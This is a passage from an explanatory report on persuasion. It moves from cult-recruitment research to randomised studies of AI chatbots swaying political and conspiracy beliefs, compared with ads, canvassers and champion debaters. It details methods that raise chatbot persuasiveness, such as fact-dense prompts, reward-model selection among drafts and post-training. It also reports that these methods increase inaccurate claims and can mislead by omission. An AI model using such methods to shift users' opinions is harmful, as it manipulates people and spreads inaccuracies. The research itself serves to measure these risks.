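Former members can describe things a group would never show a visitor. The New York Review of Books summarises an account by Chris Edwards, who joined the Unification Church after a stay at its camp in Boonville, California. When he was allowed to phone home, a member put her ear next to his to listen in. The only cards he could send had clowns and puppies on them. He was a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group.

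Many former members report lasting harm, such as nightmares, anxiety and difficulty making decisions, but it is much harder to say how common this is. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman surveyed more than 400 former members of 48 groups. About 70% of them had been deprogrammed, and 44% came from the Unification Church. Barker reports that studies have repeatedly found that deprogrammed members give considerably harsher accounts than people who left of their own accord. Deprogrammers taught people to see their time in the group as brainwashing, and the kidnapping that deprogramming sometimes involved may well have caused nightmares too.

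Michael Langone's later survey had a more varied sample. Its 301 former members came from 101 groups, and only 13% had been deprogrammed. But people who leave quietly and get on with their lives are less likely to hear about such a survey or answer it. Comparisons with the general population also have to allow for the distress many members felt before joining. Current members are no better as a sample, because they have reasons to hide their doubts from researchers and perhaps from themselves.

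Some harm is well documented without any survey. Barker describes how in 1988 a young Zimbabwean member claimed to embody the spirit of Moon's dead son, and Moon at first endorsed him. The Zimbabwean made members confess their sins, and he beat some of them, one so badly that the victim needed hospital treatment. Most people leave such groups, but some suffer abuse like this first.

### Experiments on courses and sermons

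Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a cult, but a few have studied milder programmes with a comparison group. Jeffrey Fisher and colleagues (1989) studied the Forum, a commercial self-improvement course in which a large group spent several long, emotional days with a trainer. Critics had accused such courses of brainwashing, while many participants said the courses had transformed their lives. The study compared participants with similar people whom the participants had nominated. Shortly after the course, participants felt somewhat more in control of their lives, but this effect had disappeared 18 months later. The study found no other lasting psychological effect, good or bad. It was not fully randomised because participants had chosen to pay for the course, but this would more likely have exaggerated the benefits than hidden them.

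Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan (2021) ran the one large randomised trial of religious persuasion. They worked with a Christian charity in the Philippines that offered very poor households a 15-week programme led by local pastors. Each week included half an hour of Protestant teaching, along with lessons on health and earning a living. The researchers randomly assigned communities to receive the whole programme, only the religious teaching, only the practical lessons or nothing. They compared more than 6,000 households across these groups to separate the effect of the religious teaching from that of the practical lessons.

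Six months after the programme ended, people who had been offered the religious teaching were more religious and had higher household incomes than those who had not. They were no more satisfied with their lives. After 30 months, they were no longer more religious, but they were still less likely to call themselves Catholic and more likely to call themselves Protestant.

This is a substantial result for seven and a half hours of teaching. It lasted far longer than the effect of a political advertisement, perhaps because someone who changes church also gains a new congregation and pastor. That would fit Schein's prediction about the former prisoners, but the trial did not test this explanation. The trial also cannot isolate the effect of the words, since a pastor taught them every week to a group of neighbours.

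A much more famous study seemed to show that a close group could sustain its members' beliefs even after events had disproved them. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue believers. According to the book, when nothing happened, the members who had waited together became more committed and began trying to convert others.

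Thomas Kelly challenged this account in 2025, after reading Festinger's archived papers. He found that the group had tried to win converts before the prophecy failed, and that most members gave up their beliefs soon afterwards. The researchers' undercover observers had also influenced the group. Riecken, for example, let members treat him as a special spiritual authority. Psychologists have other evidence that people sometimes defend beliefs they have invested in, but this case is no longer good evidence that a group can protect a belief from almost anything.

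### Which ingredients text can supply

The strongest effects in this research come from programmes that combine words with many other kinds of pressure. A persuader that can only send text, whether a pamphlet, a website or a chatbot, has some of these ingredients and lacks others:

| Ingredient | Can a text-only persuader supply it? |
|---|---|
| A doctrine with its own vocabulary | Yes |
| Frequent repetition | Yes, while the person keeps reading |
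| Attention and approval | Yes, if it can reply |
| Confession | Partly, since people may tell it their secrets, but no group is there to hear them |
| Friends who share the belief | Only by imitating them or introducing real ones |
| Control over other sources of information | No, unless its operator also controls those sources |
| Control over sleep, food and time | No |
| Punishment and a high cost of leaving | Mostly no, apart from threats and the loss of the relationship itself |

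A website lacks most of what the researchers considered essential. Lifton put control of the environment first, Schein found that social control achieved more than indoctrination, and Zablocki's theory depends on how much members would lose by leaving. A reader who stops believing a website can close it without losing a home or a marriage.

Bonds are the most uncertain entry, because some people become attached to AI companions, and chatbots have sometimes reinforced users' delusions. A chatbot could be especially influential with someone who has few other people to talk to, if Galanter's finding about weak outside ties also applies to machines. But that person would already be isolated, whereas a recruitment camp could isolate people by taking them away for three weeks and listening to their phone calls.

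Text could also bring people to a group that then persuades them in person. Suppose a movement uses AI to send personal invitations to ten million people, and one in 1,000 comes to a weekend workshop. If the same share of guests joined as at the London workshop, 400 of the 10,000 would be full-time members two years later. The invitations would cost very little, but the movement would still need enough people to look after 10,000 guests. According to the Spectator's review, the church's hosts did not leave a guest alone for a moment.

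## Conversation with a chatbot compared with reading a text

Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot can reply to a reader's objections. The experiment that first drew wide attention to this, in 2024, was about conspiracy theories, which psychologists had found very hard to argue people out of. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them of it. GPT-4 summed up the belief in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the belief with one group over three rounds of conversation. Their confidence fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Confidence hardly changed among participants who talked to the model about something else.

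In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two original experiments, compared with 0.52 for the op-eds. This may exaggerate the difference, because the conspiracy experiments included only people who already leaned towards the belief. Their answers would have varied less than the general public's, which can make the same change look larger in standard deviations. Even so, the effects are large for conversations of less than ten minutes. But nobody in the 2024 experiments read the arguments as a text, so the results could not show whether the conversation itself mattered.

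### The same case as a conversation and as a text

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, compares conversation with a chatbot to reading a text. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and their colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults in three studies. Many people took part more than once, and a correction in February 2026 clarified that the larger number counts responses, not participants.

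Each participant in the main groups talked to one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen on one of 707 political issues, in areas such as housing, immigration and defence. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how far opinion moved compared with the control group, on a 0 to 100 scale.

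| | Static message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, immediately afterwards | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o, one month later | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.5, immediately afterwards | 6.9 | 10.5 |

In a direct comparison, conversation was more persuasive than reading a text by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. The paper describes these as increases of 41% and 52%, although 2.94 points on top of 6.1 is an increase of 48%.

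The paper's main text emphasises that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The supplementary tables show that about half of the static message's effect also remained, so almost all of conversation's advantage had disappeared. The estimates are imprecise, and conversation could still have been ahead by a point or two. On this evidence, talking to a chatbot changes what people say immediately afterwards more than reading a text does, but may have little or no advantage a month later.

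### Why other experiments found no advantage

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a different conclusion even about the immediate effect. In two studies on controversial American issues, neither interacting with a model nor reading a message tailored to the reader was clearly more persuasive than reading one generic message.

Sample size could explain much of the disagreement. Hackenburg's team had enough participants to estimate that GPT-4o's advantage in conversation over a text was between 1.4 and 4.4 points. With a quarter as many people, the margin of error would have doubled, and the range would have been about zero to nearly 6. Smaller experiments could easily miss an advantage of 3 points, so their failure to find a clear difference is not good evidence that there is none.

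A conversation also usually contains far more text than a short message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words in conversations of similar length, about three times as many as in Hackenburg's static message. Part of the advantage of conversation may therefore come from people spending longer on the subject and seeing more arguments. Testing this would require a third group that read a text as long as the chatbot's side of a typical conversation.

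How much conversation adds probably also depends on the topic. The second experiment in *Just the Facts* compared a full conversation with a single message from GPT-5.2 that addressed the participant's own conspiracy theory. Both worked, and the single message was not substantially less effective. But participants had already written down what they believed and why, so the model could answer their reasons in its first message. Someone who disagrees about rail fares or planning rules may think of their objection only after they hear the argument, and a chatbot can then respond to it.

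This comparison could also have missed a moderate difference, such as the one in Hackenburg's studies, where the effect of a static message was about a third smaller than that of a conversation. The researchers calculated that 150 people in one group and 350 in the other would let them reliably detect a loss of half the effect in their first experiment. The second experiment had 364 people in the single-message group and 336 in the conversation group, which by a similar calculation would let them reliably detect a loss of about 40%.

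### Model size, training and instructions

Hackenburg's team also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Larger models were modestly more persuasive. The team estimates that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would move opinion by an extra 1.6 points, and one trained with a hundred times the computing power by an extra 3.2 points.

Post-training, the further training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour after its first training on text, had larger effects. Two versions of GPT-4o with about the same size but different post-training were 3.5 points apart. The newer one, from March 2025, was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. OpenAI was presumably not trying to make GPT-4o better at political argument, so its persuasiveness seems to have increased as a side effect of other changes.

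The researchers then trained models to persuade. In one method, they used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models, whose developers let anyone download and modify them. It added only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike, so choosing the best one made less difference. The other method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, produced no significant gain.

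With the first method, a small version of Meta's Llama became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that small can run on a laptop, so Hackenburg and colleagues warn that groups with little money could build effective persuaders outside the control of the large AI companies. However, a version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies, so a group copying the method would need access to a capable model and to tens of thousands of conversations in which people had reported their opinions before and after.

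Changing a model's instructions is much easier. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets, including a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views and experiences. These techniques may lose more of their effect than factual argument does when a machine uses them, since people may doubt that a chatbot cares about their experiences.

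To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers selected the conversations whose combination of model, training, instructions and personal information should be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, the average was 26.1 points. This is a very large effect, but it was measured immediately after the conversation and among people paid to take part.

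### Tailoring the argument to the person

Personal information made little difference to how persuasive AI was in Hackenburg's studies, although many people expect AI to persuade by learning about individuals and telling them what they want to hear. The researchers tried giving models the participant's opinion and reasons, training models on personal data, and using personal data to choose between replies. These methods added an average of 0.43 points on top of an effect of 8.5 points, and none added more than 1 point.

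*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose a campaign has one argument about cost and another about fairness. If the cost argument persuades everyone more, the campaign should send it to everyone and doesn't need data about them. If the cost argument works better on older voters and the fairness argument works better on younger ones, knowing each voter's age helps. The small gain from tailoring in Hackenburg's studies suggests that people mostly respond to the same arguments, as the American campaign advertisement experiments also found.

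However, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent in a debate experiment, and significantly more persuasive when it had a little personal information about the person it was debating. The experiment had 900 participants, so its estimate of that benefit is much less certain than Hackenburg's.

Neither result measures the value of responding to what someone has just said. In Hackenburg's studies, the chatbots without personal data still read each reply and could answer it. The studies measured what a profile adds to a conversation in which people are already explaining their views, which is unsurprisingly small. Argyle and her colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring a single message, although a profile could be more useful for a leaflet or an advertisement, which cannot adjust to the reader's responses.

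### Voters in three elections

People usually know more about presidential candidates than about most policies, and campaign contact barely persuades them in general elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters more effectively in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The researchers recruited voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

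The main outcome in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* is how strongly people preferred one candidate to the other on a 0 to 100 scale. The average effect was 2.9 points in the United States and about 10 points in both Canada and Poland. About a third of the American effect remained after 41 days.

Lin's team also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival.

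| Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in people intending to vote for that candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures are larger than the effect of a single conversation, because each one compares two groups that heard opposite sides. If one chatbot raises support for Carney by 5 points and another lowers it by 3, the difference between the groups is 8. Comparing the same people before and after their conversation gives smaller increases in support, of 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump and 5.0 for Carney. The television advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested in 2016 moved voting intentions by 0.7 points. A chatbot therefore seems to have had two or three times the effect of an advertisement in an American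 presidential race, although the conversation also took much longer.

Some of the American effect came from making supporters keener to vote. People who talked to a chatbot that agreed with them rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote, while talking to one that supported the other side had no significant effect. In Canada, the chatbots had no clear overall effect on likelihood of voting. Many people in all three countries had already said they were 100% certain to vote, so their ratings could not rise.

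The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland, which is harder to explain. Americans may have had less left to learn, since Trump had been in the news constantly for nine years. But Kalla and Broockman gave the same explanation for the failure of late campaign contact. If it is right, chatbots should also have had small effects in Canada and Poland, where the experiments took place in the last week and the last two weeks of the campaign, respectively. Perhaps a chatbot can tell voters something new even then, because it can draw on far more information than any leaflet contains and voters can ask about what matters to them.

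*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both papers by the political scientist Lisa Argyle, concludes that leading models move attitudes on political issues by roughly 10 points, and that their effect on attitudes to candidates is smaller and less consistent. Argyle also led the study that found no clear advantage for conversation. The two findings are compatible, because a conversation can move people by 10 points even if a good text would have moved them nearly as far.

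### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Comparing a chatbot with an advertisement from an earlier study is risky because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le tested both in the same survey where they could. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues: whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, or whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The persuaders argued for the lower fees and against the higher wage. The table shows how much each persuader increased the share of people who agreed with its position, compared with people who saw nothing political.

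| Persuader | Lower tuition fees (percentage points) | Against the minimum wage rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Video of a human advocate | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The last figure is less reliable than the others. A technical fault left the minimum wage video blank, so the researchers used the 9.7-point result from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The effects of all four chatbots were larger than even the unadjusted figure.

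These numbers look larger than Hackenburg's partly because the researchers counted anyone who agreed at all as a supporter and everyone else as a non-supporter. Someone who moved from neutral to slight agreement therefore counted as a new supporter, whereas the same shift might have been 10 or 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so the experiment compares two ways of campaigning but does not cleanly test conversation against a fixed message. The comparison is still useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, provided it can get people to talk to the chatbot. In a similar experiment published in 2025, an older Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

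In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on another 6,157 people. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Chen and colleagues attribute the overall increase in persuasiveness to recent gains in general ability. Those gains may explain the increase, but they do not explain the ranking, because Grok 4 had outstanding scores on tests of expert knowledge when xAI released it, yet persuaded fewer people than its rivals. Differences in post-training seem a more likely explanation, as in Hackenburg's comparison of the two versions of GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the newer ones could be more or less persuasive.

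### Why chatbots persuade

The leading explanation is that chatbots offer people many relevant facts. Hackenburg's team measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, and found that each extra claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasiveness. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the researchers could explain.

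Lin's team tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots not to use them. This cut the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Leaving out personal information did not significantly reduce persuasion.

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* removed one possible cause at a time from the conspiracy conversations. Costello and colleagues assigned 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory to the original kind of conversation or one of seven variations. The effect fell substantially only in the variation where the model could say that the theory was false but could not use evidence or reasoning to show it. Telling the model to inform people without trying to persuade them made no substantial difference, and neither did halving the length of its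 replies. An analysis of the conversations found that larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument, not with friendliness, stories or appeals to empathy.

The result for shorter replies suggests that the relevance of facts matters more than their number. An experiment that Chen and colleagues ran in August also supports this. They gave half of their chatbots the same fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg. The instructions made little difference for Claude and Grok, and they reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. GPT-4.1 may already have used about as many facts as people could follow, so adding more made its best points harder to notice. Hackenburg's team did not vary the number of claims on its own. Instructions to use evidence may also make a chatbot more specific and more confident, and these qualities may explain part of the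 effect linked to the number of claims.

Extra facts also don't seem to explain the whole advantage of conversation over text. In Hackenburg's studies, the advantage was about 3 points, and the average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims. At 0.3 points each, these claims would add 1.7 points even if the static message contained none, which is unlikely. This calculation is rough because the value of a claim may differ between formats.

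The most obvious other cause is that the chatbot can answer a person's own objections. A text on immigration might discuss wages when the reader is worried about housing. A chatbot can learn of that worry by the second message and address it for the rest of the conversation. Costello and colleagues point out that no single human debunker could have known enough to do the same for every conspiracy theory that participants named. They suggest that people might persuade just as well if they had comparable evidence to hand.

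A third explanation is that people argue back less against a machine. They may see it as neutral, or feel less embarrassed about giving way to it than to a person. In experiments published in 2025, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. This openness could make a chatbot more persuasive, but the effect on conspiracy beliefs does not seem to depend on it. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. Neither change substantially reduced the effect, so a chatbot does not need to hide its purpose to persuade people, although the groups, with about 130 people each, could have been too small to reveal a modest reduction.

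These results support Hugo Mercier's expectation that a chatbot will persuade people roughly to the extent that they find its reasons good. The results are less reassuring about whether people can tell if those reasons are true, since nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg's team used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate as well:

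| Change | Effect on persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling GPT-4o (March 2025) to use facts | Increased | Fell from 78% to 62% |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | Fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | +2.3 points | Fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | No significant change | Rose by 4.9 percentage points |

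In the conversations selected for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. A likely reason is that a model has a limited number of solid facts about a topic such as bus franchising. When instructed to provide more, it produces plausible claims that have less basis.

If so, the false claims are a by-product of making many claims, and being false does not make a claim more persuasive. Two findings suggest this. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. One model was also no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information than when they told it to use real facts. The second test is weak, though, because the instruction to invent facts raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

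The problem of inaccurate claims looks more fixable if lies don't persuade better than truths. People who want to win would have less reason to build a lying chatbot, and a developer could improve accuracy without giving up much persuasiveness, at least where the facts support the case. In the 2024 conspiracy study, a professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims to be true and the other misleading. The model in that study was arguing against beliefs that mostly contradict the evidence, so there were many true claims it could use. Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, and in those cases the evidence mostly contradicts what the chatbot is arguing for.

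In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the opponent, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the truth. The models may have learned this imbalance from their training data, but the experiments did not test the cause.

Checking claims one by one can also miss a misleading argument. David Rand, a senior author of both election and policy papers, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". For example, a chatbot arguing against a higher minimum wage could describe three real studies that found job losses and leave out ten that found none, and a fact-checker would still mark every claim accurate.

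## Human persuaders, and AI measured against them

Chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them facts, whereas deep canvassing, the human method with the best evidence, relies on stories. A campaigner talks to a voter for about ten minutes, usually about a group that many people dislike. The two exchange personal experiences, and the campaigner avoids judging what the voter says.

### Deep canvassing

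Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe how the conversation works. Canvassers knocked unannounced, then asked voters what they thought of a policy and what they saw as the arguments on each side. The two then exchanged stories. When the topic was unauthorised immigration, canvassers talked about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion when they really needed it. They then asked questions that encouraged voters to draw their own conclusions from these stories, hoping voters would say something aloud that conflicted with their earlier view. Canvassers only then corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported the policy. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and why.

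David Broockman and Joshua Kalla first tested the method in Miami, in a study published in 2016. Canvassers talked to some voters about transgender people and to others about recycling. The conversations about transgender people made voters about 10 points warmer towards them on a 0 to 100 scale. Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians had warmed by less than that between 1998 and 2012. Those who had talked about transgender people were still more accepting three months later.

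The effect in the Miami study could have come from almost any part of the conversation, so Kalla and Broockman ran an experiment on immigration to test the stories separately. It took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections, while Donald Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. Canvassers had the full conversation with some voters. They left out the stories with others, but made the same arguments and corrected the same misconceptions. A control group had a one-minute chat about something else. The full conversation raised the average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33%, and its overall effect was still detectable about four and a half months later. The version without stories had no detectable effect.

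The table shows the average effects in these studies and in two further experiments about transgender people, in standard deviations.

| Topic and version | Everyone who answered the door or phone | People who began the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami: stories and a video | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigration: stories | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigration: arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people: stories and a video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
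| Transgender people: a stranger's story on video only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people: stories by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The full immigration conversations averaged 11 minutes and those without stories averaged only 5, so the extra time could explain some of the difference. But Kalla and Broockman point out that longer conversations did no better in the experiment with the video. In that experiment, voters who only watched and discussed a transgender woman's story changed about as much as those who also told their own, although the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a difference.

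Campaigners have often credited deep canvassing's success to the listening. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues tested this in *Listen for a change?* (2025), in which trained canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. They separately randomised whether canvassers told an immigrant's story and whether canvassers practised non-judgemental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy for at least five weeks. Listening gave people a better impression of the canvasser and made them think more about the conversation, but did not make the story more persuasive.

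An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small compared with the 0.52 for an op-ed, but the canvassers were trying to change strongly held attitudes during an election campaign, when ordinary campaign contact persuades almost nobody. The method is slow. In the immigration experiment, canvassers reached about 30% of the people on their lists, and about 70% of those they tried to have the full conversation with completed it. So roughly one in five of the people a campaign wanted to talk to completed the conversation, which took 11 minutes of a canvasser's time per person.

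A chatbot could have such conversations with far more people, if the method still works when a machine uses it. The method did relatively poorly in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments on policy issues. But *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that an empathetic dialogue and an immersive role-play with a chatbot were both effective, including in a second study with 250 people in Kenya. Perhaps the method suits attitudes towards a group of people better than it suits opinions on policy, whether a person or a chatbot uses it.

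### Motivational interviewing

Counsellors use a related method, motivational interviewing, to change behaviour. William Miller introduced it in 1983 for people with alcohol problems. The counsellor asks questions that lead clients to voice their own reasons for change, rather than telling them why they should stop drinking, and then helps them plan the change.

Cochrane's 2023 review, *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs*, pooled 93 trials with 22,776 people. Compared with no treatment, motivational interviewing reduced substance use by 0.48 standard deviations immediately afterwards, although this estimate comes from only 471 people. The effect was 0.20 at the first follow-ups and 0.12 at later ones. There was little or no difference between motivational interviewing and other active treatments, such as an educational programme about drugs. The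 reviewers had low confidence in most of these estimates because many trials had weaknesses.

The evidence on other habits is no stronger. Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, examined 155 pooled comparisons covering problems from smoking to diabetes. Only 11 gave moderate-quality evidence of a benefit, and these benefits were small and mostly lasted less than six months. Trained counsellors therefore seem to change habits only a little, though they often have an hour or more with a client.

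### From parity to a clear lead

Until recently, AI and humans seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

This was a fair summary of the studies that existed when their search ended in May 2025, but many of those studies used weak models or weak human persuaders. Five of the 12 comparisons involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven, people read a single text rather than having a conversation. The human persuader was often an ordinary member of the public, and in the study by Chen and colleagues it was a teacher on video giving a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy. Results also varied widely between studies, so an average near zero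 did not mean that AI and humans were evenly matched in every study.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which AI and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, had a text conversation with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human, but participants could probably identify the AI because it could write 300 words in under a second. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

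The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The researchers told them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a three-week, four-round tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed to change people's minds. They invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten positions by voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

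| Human persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | The issues, a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
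| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice, 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the ordinary members of the public also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For each conversation, the tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus based on how well they did compared with AI.

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, perhaps because those who already agreed had less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader separately. The best, a coached debater, moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with almost 14 for AI in the same experiments. The estimation method pulls individual results towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates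 were significantly above AI's, fewer than chance alone would produce.

In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on personal stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is not a fair test of deep canvassing, because persuaders chose their own approach and the debaters had picked issues that suited argument.

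The debaters were coached over two four-hour sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They could also see how far each conversation had changed the other person's mind. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

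The table slightly understates how much the gap narrowed, because the 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters uses AI's average across three experiments. In the first experiment alone, AI led them by 6.0 points. The narrowing from 6.0 to 4.1 points is larger than the debaters' own improvement, so nearly half of it seems to come from AI doing slightly worse the second time.

### Speed and length

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Over seven messages, a debater would write about 380 words and keep the other person waiting for 11 minutes. AI would write more than 2,000 words and leave almost all of that time for reading and replying.

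Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which AI had to keep to the debaters' pace. Its messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. AI at full speed beat the slowed version by 4.2 points.

So AI's lead over the best humans seems to come mostly from how much it can write in the time available. But even at human speed, it matched champion debaters who had spent 16 paid hours researching the issues, and it had about twice the effect of ordinary members of the public.

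It is less clear why the extra words help, but the researchers think it is because longer messages contain more checkable claims. AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The researchers compared 13 groups of human persuaders and versions of AI, and those that made more claims were generally more persuasive. When they compared conversations with similar numbers of claims, there was no longer a clear difference in how persuasive AI and humans were.

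The coached debaters do not quite fit this explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of similar length, yet was no more persuasive. The debaters may have picked better claims. Or waiting a minute and a half for every reply may make people lose interest, since participants enjoyed the slowed conversations less. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they cannot tell which mattered more. Giving people long messages slowly, or short ones instantly, would help to separate the two effects.

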